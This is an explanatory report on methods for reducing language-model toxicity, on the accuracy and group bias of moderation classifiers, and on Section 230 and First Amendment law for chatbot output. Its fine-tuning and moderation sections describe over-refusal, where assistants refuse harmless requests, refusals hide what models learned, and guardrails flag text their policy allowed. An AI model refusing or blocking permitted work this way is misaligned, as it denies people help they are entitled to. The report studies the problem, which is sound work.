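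This method, called REPO, reduced Gemma 2B's average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.486 to 0.215, while DPO reduced it to 0.244. After a little further training on non-toxic text, the DPO model's score rose to 0.304 and the REPO model's to 0.216. DPO's figures need some caution, because the paper gives exactly the same ones for further training on toxic text. In GPT-2 Medium, further training on non-toxic text raised the DPO model's score only from 0.224 to 0.237, so REPO's advantage in durability was much smaller.

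*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a blunter approach, which deletes the weights most responsible for harmful answers. After harmless fine-tuning, models with these weights deleted had lower harmfulness scores than ordinary models, by 88% for Llama 3.1 8B, 59% for Qwen2.5 14B and only 32% for Qwen2.5 32B. The method may work less well in larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

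Most detoxification studies report toxicity only right after training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) proposes a stricter test that measures how much of the unwanted behaviour disappears, how much returns after more training, and whether the model keeps its general abilities. In one version, the further training uses 6,000 examples of written reasoning, and the model is checked along the way.

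### Steering the choice of words

DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DExperts*, steers a model by changing its next-token scores. Two further models run alongside it, a non-toxic expert fine-tuned on civil comments and a toxic expert fine-tuned on abusive ones. At each step, the software calculates:

new score = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the main model's score for a token, z⁺ is the non-toxic expert's score and z⁻ is the toxic expert's. The strength, α, was 2 in the main experiments. Subtracting one expert's score from the other's cancels what the experts share, such as grammar and the style of online comments, and leaves mostly the difference in toxicity.

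Suppose the text so far is "The man next door is a" and only three words can follow. The scores below are invented.

| Word | Main model | Non-toxic expert | Toxic expert | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moron | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 58% | 1% |
| teacher | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 21% | 72% |
| saint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21% | 27% |

For "moron", the new score is 2 + 2 × (0 − 2), or −2. To get the probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. "Saint" becomes more likely although its score stays the same, because "moron" has lost most of its probability.

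DExperts first discards words to which the main model assigns a low probability. This stops the experts from introducing a polite word that makes no sense in the sentence. But if every likely word is toxic, the method can't choose a non-toxic one.

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.520 to 0.128. The method also worked on a small version of GPT-3, although they could see only the 100 highest token scores at each step. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train experts that reduced toxicity substantially. The test somewhat favours the method, because Jigsaw labelled the comments used to train the experts and its Perspective tool also scored the results. Human raters also found the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's, but by only ten percentage points.

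### The 2026 replication

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with the original experts and a strength of 1.5, generating one continuation per prompt. Without steering, 4.2% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, and none did with DExperts.

They then used prompts from ToxiGen, whose statements express prejudice without slurs or swearing, and this time 1.5% of the steered continuations were rated toxic. Surana and colleagues suggest that the toxic expert was trained mainly on explicit abuse, so it was poor at flagging politely worded stereotypes. That is plausible, but they report no ToxiGen result for GPT-2 without steering, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped. The true rate is probably higher than 1.5%, since Perspective also tends to miss implicit hate.

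Steering raised the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of the same size should take roughly three times as long as running one, so much of this tenfold increase probably came from how the researchers ran the models. On ToxiGen, the average was 3.2 seconds, but they allowed 30 tokens per continuation instead of 20, which by itself would raise the time to about 3 seconds. Surana and colleagues interpret the longer time as a sign that difficult prompts need more computation.

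Saglam and Kalogerias got a much worse result for DExperts. They used the 1,199 prompts that provoke extremely toxic text and a low temperature, which makes the model nearly always pick the most likely token. DExperts lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability over three continuations only from 0.639 to 0.562. At a low temperature, the model will still almost always pick a toxic token if it remains even slightly more likely than the alternatives. The method's success in the earlier tests may therefore depend on milder prompts and more random sampling.

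### Steering internal activity

Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead of its token scores, as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. To reduce toxicity, researchers find a direction in that state that corresponds to it, for example by training a probe or by comparing the model's average activity on toxic and civil text. They then subtract a multiple of that direction from the state at every token.

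Steering often reduces toxicity almost as much as fine-tuning does. When Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction from GPT-2's final layer, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, compared with 0.208 after DPO. Yang and colleagues found a larger gap in Llama 3.1 8B, where subtracting the probe's direction reduced toxicity from 0.496 to 0.335 and DPO reduced it to 0.241. They then adjusted many neurons separately, according to whether each one increased or decreased toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, but it made them worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

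The right steering strength is hard to set. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that the benefit levels off as the strength increases, while perplexity and repetition rise sharply beyond a certain point. Limiting how far steering could move the model's internal state reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to roughly a third.

Steering can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with toxicity. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in tests of 67 behaviours in three models, steering one behaviour commonly affected others. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. Li and colleagues rely on the overlap between such directions to explain why 4chan text made toxicity easier to steer, so this result is a problem for their explanation.

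Assistants may be harder to steer than base models. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions made them resistant to activation steering. Prompting and supervised fine-tuning were better than steering at making a model write about a chosen concept, but they failed at keeping a concept out of its output, a task closer to detoxification.

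### Adjusting the prompt's numbers

Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, changes neither the model nor its token scores. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and TIDE searches for nearby numbers that lead to a less toxic continuation:

1. The software generates a continuation and scores its toxicity. If the score is below 0.5, it stops.
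2. Otherwise, it makes several copies of the prompt's embeddings, adds small random changes to each and scores the continuation that each copy produces.
3. It estimates which changes raise toxicity:

g = average of [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ × U

4. It moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction, without letting them stray far from the original, and goes back to step 1.

X is the prompt's embeddings, U the random changes, μ their size and Φ the toxicity score of the continuation. Changes that raise the score are added to g, and changes that lower it are subtracted. The adjusted embeddings always stayed closest to their original tokens, so the prompt still reads the same.

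The next table compares TIDE with other methods on the 1,199 difficult prompts. RAD uses a trained reward model to adjust token scores, and DeStein is a form of activation steering.

| Method, applied to GPT-2 Large | Toxicity probability (3 samples) | Expected maximum toxicity (3 samples) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| RAD, medium strength | 0.066 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
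| DeStein | 0.062 | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 0.156 | 5.53 |

Toxicity probability, which is very low for TIDE, favors the method because it retries until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the evaluation uses Perspective with the same threshold. Expected maximum toxicity is a fairer comparison. On that measure, TIDE matched RAD and did slightly worse than DeStein, though its text was more fluent than either's. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the output with Detoxify, and TIDE's was still less toxic than that of the other methods at similar perplexity.

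The study compared TIDE with six other methods, but not with the simplest use of a toxicity scorer, which is to generate several continuations and keep the least toxic one. TIDE also generates and scores multiple continuations, 17 at each step with Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone using the published version will need a different scorer once Perspective closes.

### Fluency, speed and needless refusals

Fine-tuning usually reduces fluency only slightly. DPO raised GPT-2 Medium's perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3 in Lee's experiment, and neither DPO nor REPO lowered Gemma 2B's score on a broad multiple-choice test. DExperts raised the perplexity of GPT-2 Large's output from 25.5 to 32.4, although human raters found the steered text just as fluent. Perplexity is only a rough guide to quality, partly because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

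The bigger difference between fine-tuning and steering is speed. A fine-tuned model generates text as fast as before, because the extra computation is done only once, during training. When Coalson and colleagues applied their penalty on toxic tokens to an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters, they reduced toxicity substantially with about 0.13% of the computation used in pretraining. Steering with extra models or repeated attempts slows every answer. TIDE took up to 9 seconds to generate 20 tokens, which would be too slow for most chatbots, while RAD took about 1 second. Activation steering adds almost no delay, because it only adds or subtracts a few numbers at each token.

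Training an assistant to avoid harmful answers can also make it refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this, because if refusals are the preferred answer in every pair, training can lower the loss by making refusals more likely for all requests. A developer can counter this by adding pairs in which a helpful answer to a sensitive but harmless question is preferred to a refusal. If a developer uses the Perspective scorer to choose the preferred answers, the model could also learn to avoid discussing gay people, because Perspective has rated harmless sentences about them as toxic.

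A refusal can also hide information that the model has learned. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models with 1.53 million survey responses about values from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a question, the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers often matched the survey better than the answers it wrote freely. In one open model, the researchers traced part of this suppression to a feature that may have come from DPO training.

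The experiments by Lee, Yang, Liu and Saglam can't measure how often their methods would make a model refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), because they used base models, which continue a text instead of answering requests.

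## What do moderation classifiers catch, and what do they wrongly flag?

A moderation classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or disallowed while a system is in use. In recent tests, some classifiers missed a third to a half of harmful text, while others caught nearly all of it but flagged many harmless posts. Toxic output is rare in most products, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the text it flags. Several classifiers also flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often than sentences about other people.

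### From prompt to answer

Suppose a tenant asks a housing company's chatbot for help with a complaint and calls the caretaker a worthless parasite. A typical system handles the message in four steps:

1. The deployer's software sends the prompt to the classifier, which returns a score for each kind of harm. The prompt might score 0.6 for harassment and almost 0 for everything else.
2. The software compares these scores with the deployer's thresholds. If the threshold for harassment is 0.8, the prompt passes and the assistant drafts a letter.
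3. The classifier checks the draft, which may repeat the insult.
4. If the draft scores too high, the software can block it, have the assistant rewrite it, show it with a warning or send it to a person for review.

OpenAI's moderation guide describes a service that returns the model's answer together with scores for both the prompt and the answer. The model answers regardless of the prompt's score, so the deployer has to check the scores before showing the answer. This doesn't work for products that display each word as the model writes it, because the scores arrive only when the answer is complete. If a check fails and returns an error, the deployer must decide whether to show the unchecked answer. A refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request, and OpenAI advises deployers not to block content automatically based on the scores.

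For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first uses a small, fast classifier to pick out anything that might be relevant, then a slower reasoning model to examine it, according to the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In some launches, this kind of reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of all computation.

### The main kinds of classifier

Most classifiers learn a fixed list of harms from labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels text as safe or unsafe and sorts unsafe text into 14 categories, such as hate, privacy and weapons. OpenAI's free online moderation service scores text in 13 categories. Its "hate" category covers attacks based on traits such as race, gender or religion, while abuse of other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. A developer who wants to change these definitions usually has to retrain the classifier.

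Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, adds a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the deployer's rules. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team found such text by splitting their training data in half and training two models on each half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model flagged text more readily than the other. They then ran each pair of models on the half it hadn't been trained on, and labelled a text as controversial if the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks text that is borderline under Alibaba's own policy, which may not be the text that different communities would disagree about.

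A deployer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Another version of Qwen3Guard scores each token as the assistant writes it, so the software can stop an answer partway through.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy written by the deployer and the text to be checked, and returns a decision with the reasoning behind it. A gaming forum could use it to allow trash talk but ban threats, and could change the rule by editing a sentence in the policy. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, from the French company Mistral. It also follows a written policy, and answers a yes-or-no question about each text.

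### Accuracy in developers' tests

These tests often use four measures. Recall is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Developers often combine precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

In Meta's own tests, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of unsafe English outputs and 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it flagged 43% of unsafe outputs and 3% of safe ones.

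OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates the moderation endpoint on a measure that summarises precision across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The endpoint scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.83 for harassment, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment. OpenAI published the document in June 2026, but the measurements date from September 2024.

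The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for its 8-billion-parameter model on seven English sets of prompts, compared with 87.0% for the best competitor. But that average uses whichever of the model's two modes scored higher on each set. In either mode alone, the average is about 86%, which is no better than the best competitor. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, the model scored 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode, while on Aegis it scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. The better mode presumably depends on how strictly each test's creators defined harm, and a deployer can't look up which mode will work better for its own users.

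The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, with 120 billion parameters, scored 79.3% on ToxicChat, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). That is slightly below Qwen3Guard's loose mode, although the two teams may have set up the test differently. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that works directly from a policy. Given several policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard labelled only 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them.

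Set-up can greatly affect a classifier's score. On a public set of texts that OpenAI released in 2022, the Qwen Team measured an F1 of 79.5% for Llama Guard 3, while Mendu and colleagues measured 66%. Mendu and colleagues also measured 66% for Perspective. In their test, Llama Guard found 81% of the toxic texts and Perspective only 55%, but 44% of Llama Guard's flags were wrong, compared with 18% of Perspective's.

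### Accuracy in independent tests

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested classifiers on the same texts, about half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses.

General-purpose models varied even more when Hu tested them on the same task. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, including one in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of the harmless texts but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. That statement contains no slur, and Perspective is also weak at detecting this kind of implicit hate.

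*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow long policies. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with a policy of about 16 rules and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard gave exactly the right list in 38.6% of cases. Adding exceptions and conditions, which brought the average policy to about 29 rules, reduced this to 2.0%. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 54.0% without these additions and 35.3% with them.

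An exact match is a demanding standard because the model must get every rule right. If its errors on different rules were independent, an exact-match rate of 38.6% would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each rule, and 2.0% to about 87%. The model did far better when it checked one rule at a time, getting the full list right in 42.3% of cases even with exceptions and conditions. A deployer can therefore improve accuracy by splitting its policy into separate rules, but must then run the classifier once for each rule.

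### Why most flags can be wrong

These tests contain far more harmful text than a chatbot normally produces. Suppose an assistant writes a million answers and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are toxic. A classifier with 90% recall flags 900 of these. If it also has a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless answers. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged answers are toxic, so the precision is 8.3%. In general:

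precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the base rate (the share of texts that are toxic), R is recall and F is the false alarm rate. If half the texts were toxic, as in Hu's test, the same classifier's precision would be 99%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% to reach 50% precision. Llama Guard 4's false alarm rate in Meta's English test was more than 100 times that, though ordinary answers are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in that test.

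In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) observed this effect on real posts from the social media platform Bluesky. They labelled 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe, and 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had flagged, of which 83.7% were unsafe. They then tested several models, giving most of them Bluesky's written policy.

| Model | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Precision, flagged posts | Recall, flagged posts |
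|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Using its own categories, 93% of the posts Llama Guard 4 flagged in one set were correctly flagged, compared with 9% in the other. Its false alarm rate on the random posts works out at about 11%, the same as in Meta's English test. Llama 4, the general-purpose model from which Meta built Llama Guard 4, did better than Llama Guard 4 on the random posts. Shieldstral caught almost everything but flagged 34% of all the random posts.

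The recall figures for the random posts are rough because fewer than 30 of those posts were unsafe. The posts also included images and were written by people rather than chatbots, so the results are better evidence of the base rate's effect than of accuracy on chatbot output.

Whether low precision matters depends on what the deployer does with the flags. In the example with a million answers, blocking every flagged answer would stop about 11 harmless answers for each toxic one. This is worthwhile only if showing a toxic answer is more than about 11 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which might be true for a children's tutoring service but probably isn't for a tool for novelists. Having a person review the flagged answers instead would take about 180 hours, at a minute each.

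A second classifier can reduce this work, as in OpenAI's two-stage system. If it kept 95% of the correctly flagged answers and 5% of the false alarms, 855 toxic and about 500 harmless answers would remain, and precision would rise to 63%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a harmless answer that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely to be flagged by another.

### Which groups get flagged more often

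False alarms also affect some groups more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and traced this bias to the human labels in the training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the word list used to filter C4 and found that it had removed harmless text by and about gay people along with pornography.

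Detoxification can pass a classifier's biases on to the language model. Xu and colleagues reported in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that detoxified models got worse at predicting African American English and text that mentions minorities. Welbl and colleagues reported similar losses in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits seven systems. Four are filters for training data: a list of slurs (Hatebase), a list of sexual words (Shutterstock), the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The other three are guardrails: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

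The researchers took sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. Their main comparison covers the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged. For each group, the table shows how many of the sentences about it a given system flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
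| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Shutterstock and the three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people (those who are not transgender). They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Shutterstock and Qwen3Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men, but Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged them slightly less often.

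These percentages would be much lower for ordinary sentences, because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one filter. This selection also makes it hard to tell why the groups differ. Shutterstock's list consists of sexual words, so many of the sentences probably came from sexual pages. If the ones about transgender people were more often pornographic, a guardrail would flag them more often even if the word "transgender" had no effect on its output. Stranisci and colleagues didn't rule this out by testing sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned.

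The figures for Central America have a similar problem. Shutterstock and Qwen3Guard flagged about 99% of the sentences that mentioned the region and Llama Guard flagged 96%, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8%. These rates may come from a batch of similar pages rather than from a general bias against the region. Whatever the cause, a developer who removed all the flagged sentences would have less text about the people mentioned in them.

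The researchers also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged. In one sentence they would have kept, a reviewer praised the characters of a young lesbian and an African American drag queen.

However, the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. Two annotators are also too few to represent the groups concerned, and they agreed on only 85% of the sentences.

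The question matters too, because a sentence can be worth keeping in training data and still be wrong for a chatbot to write. For example, annotators kept some text for the visibility of sex workers, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad. All three guardrails had flagged the advertisement, as many deployers would want.

### Reducing wrongful flags

One remedy is to train classifiers to distinguish discussing harm from promoting it. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on their safe, topical and toxic classes. It had an F1 of 85% for toxic pages overall, but for hate and violence its precision was only 59% and its recall 44%. Most of its false alarms were pages that only reported harm. HarmFormer was trained on GPT-4o's labels, which contained the same mistake. Larger models still make this kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could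 mistake a statement for the chatbot's own view even when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it.

Another remedy is to add training examples that stop a classifier from relying on particular words. OpenAI completed sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, such as "black blanket". It labelled the sentences about people as hateful and those about objects as safe, so the word "black" alone was no longer a reliable sign of hate. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised an earlier classifier's score for hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55. OpenAI says this reduced the bias to some degree, but the examples about objects don't teach the classifier that a friendly sentence about a group is safe.

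Deployers can also set thresholds and rules to suit the context, because a word that is abusive in a customer service chat may be necessary in a history lesson. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to a short list of harms roughly halved the number of posts that general-purpose models flagged. In their test of 1,000 harmless posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% with its own categories and 4.5% with Bluesky's policy.

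Moderation models don't always follow the rules they are given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that models sometimes applied general ideas of safety instead and flagged text that the written criterion allowed. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail trained to ignore risks that the current policy doesn't cover, but its policy-following accuracy was only 74%, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model.

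Changing a threshold doesn't remove bias between groups. If a classifier gives higher scores to harmless sentences about transgender people, raising the threshold will reduce false alarms for everyone, but the classifier may still wrongly flag these sentences more often than harmless sentences about other groups. A deployer that uses OpenAI's moderation endpoint may have to reset its thresholds after each upgrade.

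Human review is the last safeguard. Hu tested what happens when people review the half of a model's decisions in which it is least confident. Among the decisions left to the model, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo. Such review misses errors that a model makes confidently, and all six general-purpose models were overconfident.

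Users can report some of these errors if they have a way to appeal. An appeal doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, but it works only if the system tells users that it has blocked something. Appeals also can't help people whose web pages a filter has removed from training data, because they normally never find out.

People disagree about borderline cases as well. In a study by Majumdar and colleagues, two of the researchers independently reviewed posts that one model had labelled rude and another safe. They agreed on the better label only 40% of the time, so the outcome of an appeal over rudeness could depend heavily on who reviews it.

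## Does US law shield AI companies from claims over output?

Insulting or hateful speech is mostly lawful in the United States, so a toxic answer from a chatbot rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. If an answer does break the law, for example by falsely accusing someone of a crime, the company behind it has two possible defences. One is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The other is Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of other people's content. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composes. In the closest case, over AI-written advertisements, a judge rejected the Section 230 defence at an early stage.

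### When abuse is unlawful

The First Amendment restricts governments, including courts that award damages in private lawsuits. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a soldier's father could not collect damages for his distress after church members picketed near his son's funeral with hateful signs. The amendment has no general exception for hate speech, so a person who posted the praise of Hitler that Grok produced in July 2025 would normally have broken no US law. A private developer can still filter out abuse that the government couldn't ban.

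Abusive speech can still be unlawful in several situations:

- Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Calling a teacher an idiot is an opinion, but saying that the teacher has a conviction for theft is a statement of fact.
- A true threat is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit violence. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a criminal conviction requires that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening.
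- Incitement is speech that aims at immediate lawbreaking and is likely to cause it, according to *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Praising violence in general doesn't qualify.
- Harassment laws vary between states but usually cover repeated conduct aimed at a particular person, so one rude answer would rarely be enough.
- Employment discrimination law covers abuse based on traits such as race, sex or religion if it is severe or frequent enough to create a hostile workplace. An employer that kept using a chatbot that called its staff racial slurs could face such a claim.

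A toxicity score is a poor guide to legal liability. It misses politely worded defamation, and it doesn't measure what the speaker knew or intended. Threats and incitement depend on that knowledge or intent, so a court would have to examine the state of mind of the people who built, deployed or prompted the model, as well as the output.

### What Section 230 requires

If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the author is responsible and Meta, which owns Facebook, is not. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, uses a similar example to explain the statute. To get this protection, a defendant has to meet three requirements:

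1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website or an app. A chatbot that many people reach over the internet probably qualifies.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information. A defamation claim does this, but a claim that a product has a dangerous design may not.
3. The information came from "another information content provider".

Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a single sentence can have several providers. Tran (2026) notes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* that the statute has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking. A separate part of the statute protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

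The third requirement is the difficult one for a model that learned from other people's posts. Suppose one forum post says that a teacher is under investigation, and another says that a different teacher stole school money. If a chatbot searches the web and quotes either post, the words clearly come from someone else. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, says that companies often keep their immunity when a chatbot extracts text in this way (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*).

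But if the model mixes up the posts and writes that the first teacher stole the money, nobody else has made that accusation. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Here the model created the unlawful part, the false link between the first teacher and the theft.

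Output is harder to classify when a model repeats a memorised accusation word for word, or puts a real accusation from a forum into new words. Courts have allowed website operators to make minor edits to other people's posts without losing protection, so a developer could argue that a close paraphrase deserves the same treatment. That argument doesn't cover most chatbot answers, which are new sentences with no single source.

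### The case for and against immunity

The main argument for immunity is that the user's prompt determines the output. Jess Miers, then at the industry group Chamber of Progress, argued that output depends entirely on what users ask for, so users should be liable for it. She conceded that this would be hard to prove in court, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, set out a related argument about neutral tools. Courts have protected tools that work the same way whether or not a customer's purpose is lawful, even when the company knows some customers misuse them. A text generator also handles a fraudster's prompt the same way as an honest advertiser's.

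The first argument is weak when the user doesn't supply the harmful part, which is often the case. If someone asks what a teacher is known for and the chatbot falsely answers that the teacher committed theft, the user has contributed nothing to the accusation. Even if the user did contribute, the developer can still be responsible "in part". The argument is much stronger if a user types an accusation and asks the chatbot only to correct the grammar.

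Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both oppose extending it to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Cox said in 2023 that the law would be no defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content, because it protects only services that did not help create the content at issue. Legislators' later opinions don't bind courts, but Cox's follows the statute's wording closely. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond selecting other people's content and so lack protection. The Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on that point.

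Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has also moved away from full immunity. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partly creators of the output. She still thinks liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

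A developer might also claim that the chatbot is the other "content provider". Eugene Volokh, a law professor, objects that immunity for libellous output would leave the injured person with nobody to sue. A model has no legal personality, so it can't be sued, and it has no money to pay damages.

The statute's wording supports immunity more strongly for text that a model quotes than for sentences it composes. For example, if a user's post on X falsely calls someone a thief, the company is hosting another person's words. But if Grok adds in the same thread that the person also took bribes, the new accusation comes from the company's own product.

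### The closest rulings

Most of the related decisions concern advertisements and social media feeds. The table lists what the company's software did in each case and how the court applied Section 230.

| Case | What the software did | Result under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Changed the appearance of scam ads to attract more attention | No protection at the dismissal stage |
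| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Allegedly generated text and images for scam ads | No protection at the dismissal stage |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Showed scam ads to more people | Protected |
| *Ryan v. X* (2024) | Moderated users' content | Protected |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommended a dangerous video to a child | No protection |
| *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) | Recommended users' content | Protected |

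*Bouck* is the case most relevant to chatbots. Fraudsters had used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw people into buying Chinese penny stocks. The victims said that the fraudsters had written some of the ads with Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that expands an advertiser's idea into finished ads. In the judge's example, a scammer asks for an ad promising enormous weekly returns, and the tool adds a line such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The judge reasoned that Meta would have created that line, even though the scammer inspired it. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a user's colleague when the user asks for a mean joke about them.

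The same judge on the same day dismissed claims in *Suddeth* that Meta had amplified similar ads, because the fraudsters alone had created the content. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the two rulings could be read together to mean that Section 230 may cover a model that repeats existing material exactly, but not one that produces something new.

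According to Baran and colleagues, *Bouck* went further than *Forrest* because the court treated Meta as a possible creator of the ads as well as a contributor to them. A claimant who sues a company for helping someone else break the law usually has to prove that the company knew about the wrongdoing. A creator can be directly liable, and some claims, such as false advertising under federal law, don't require proof of intent.

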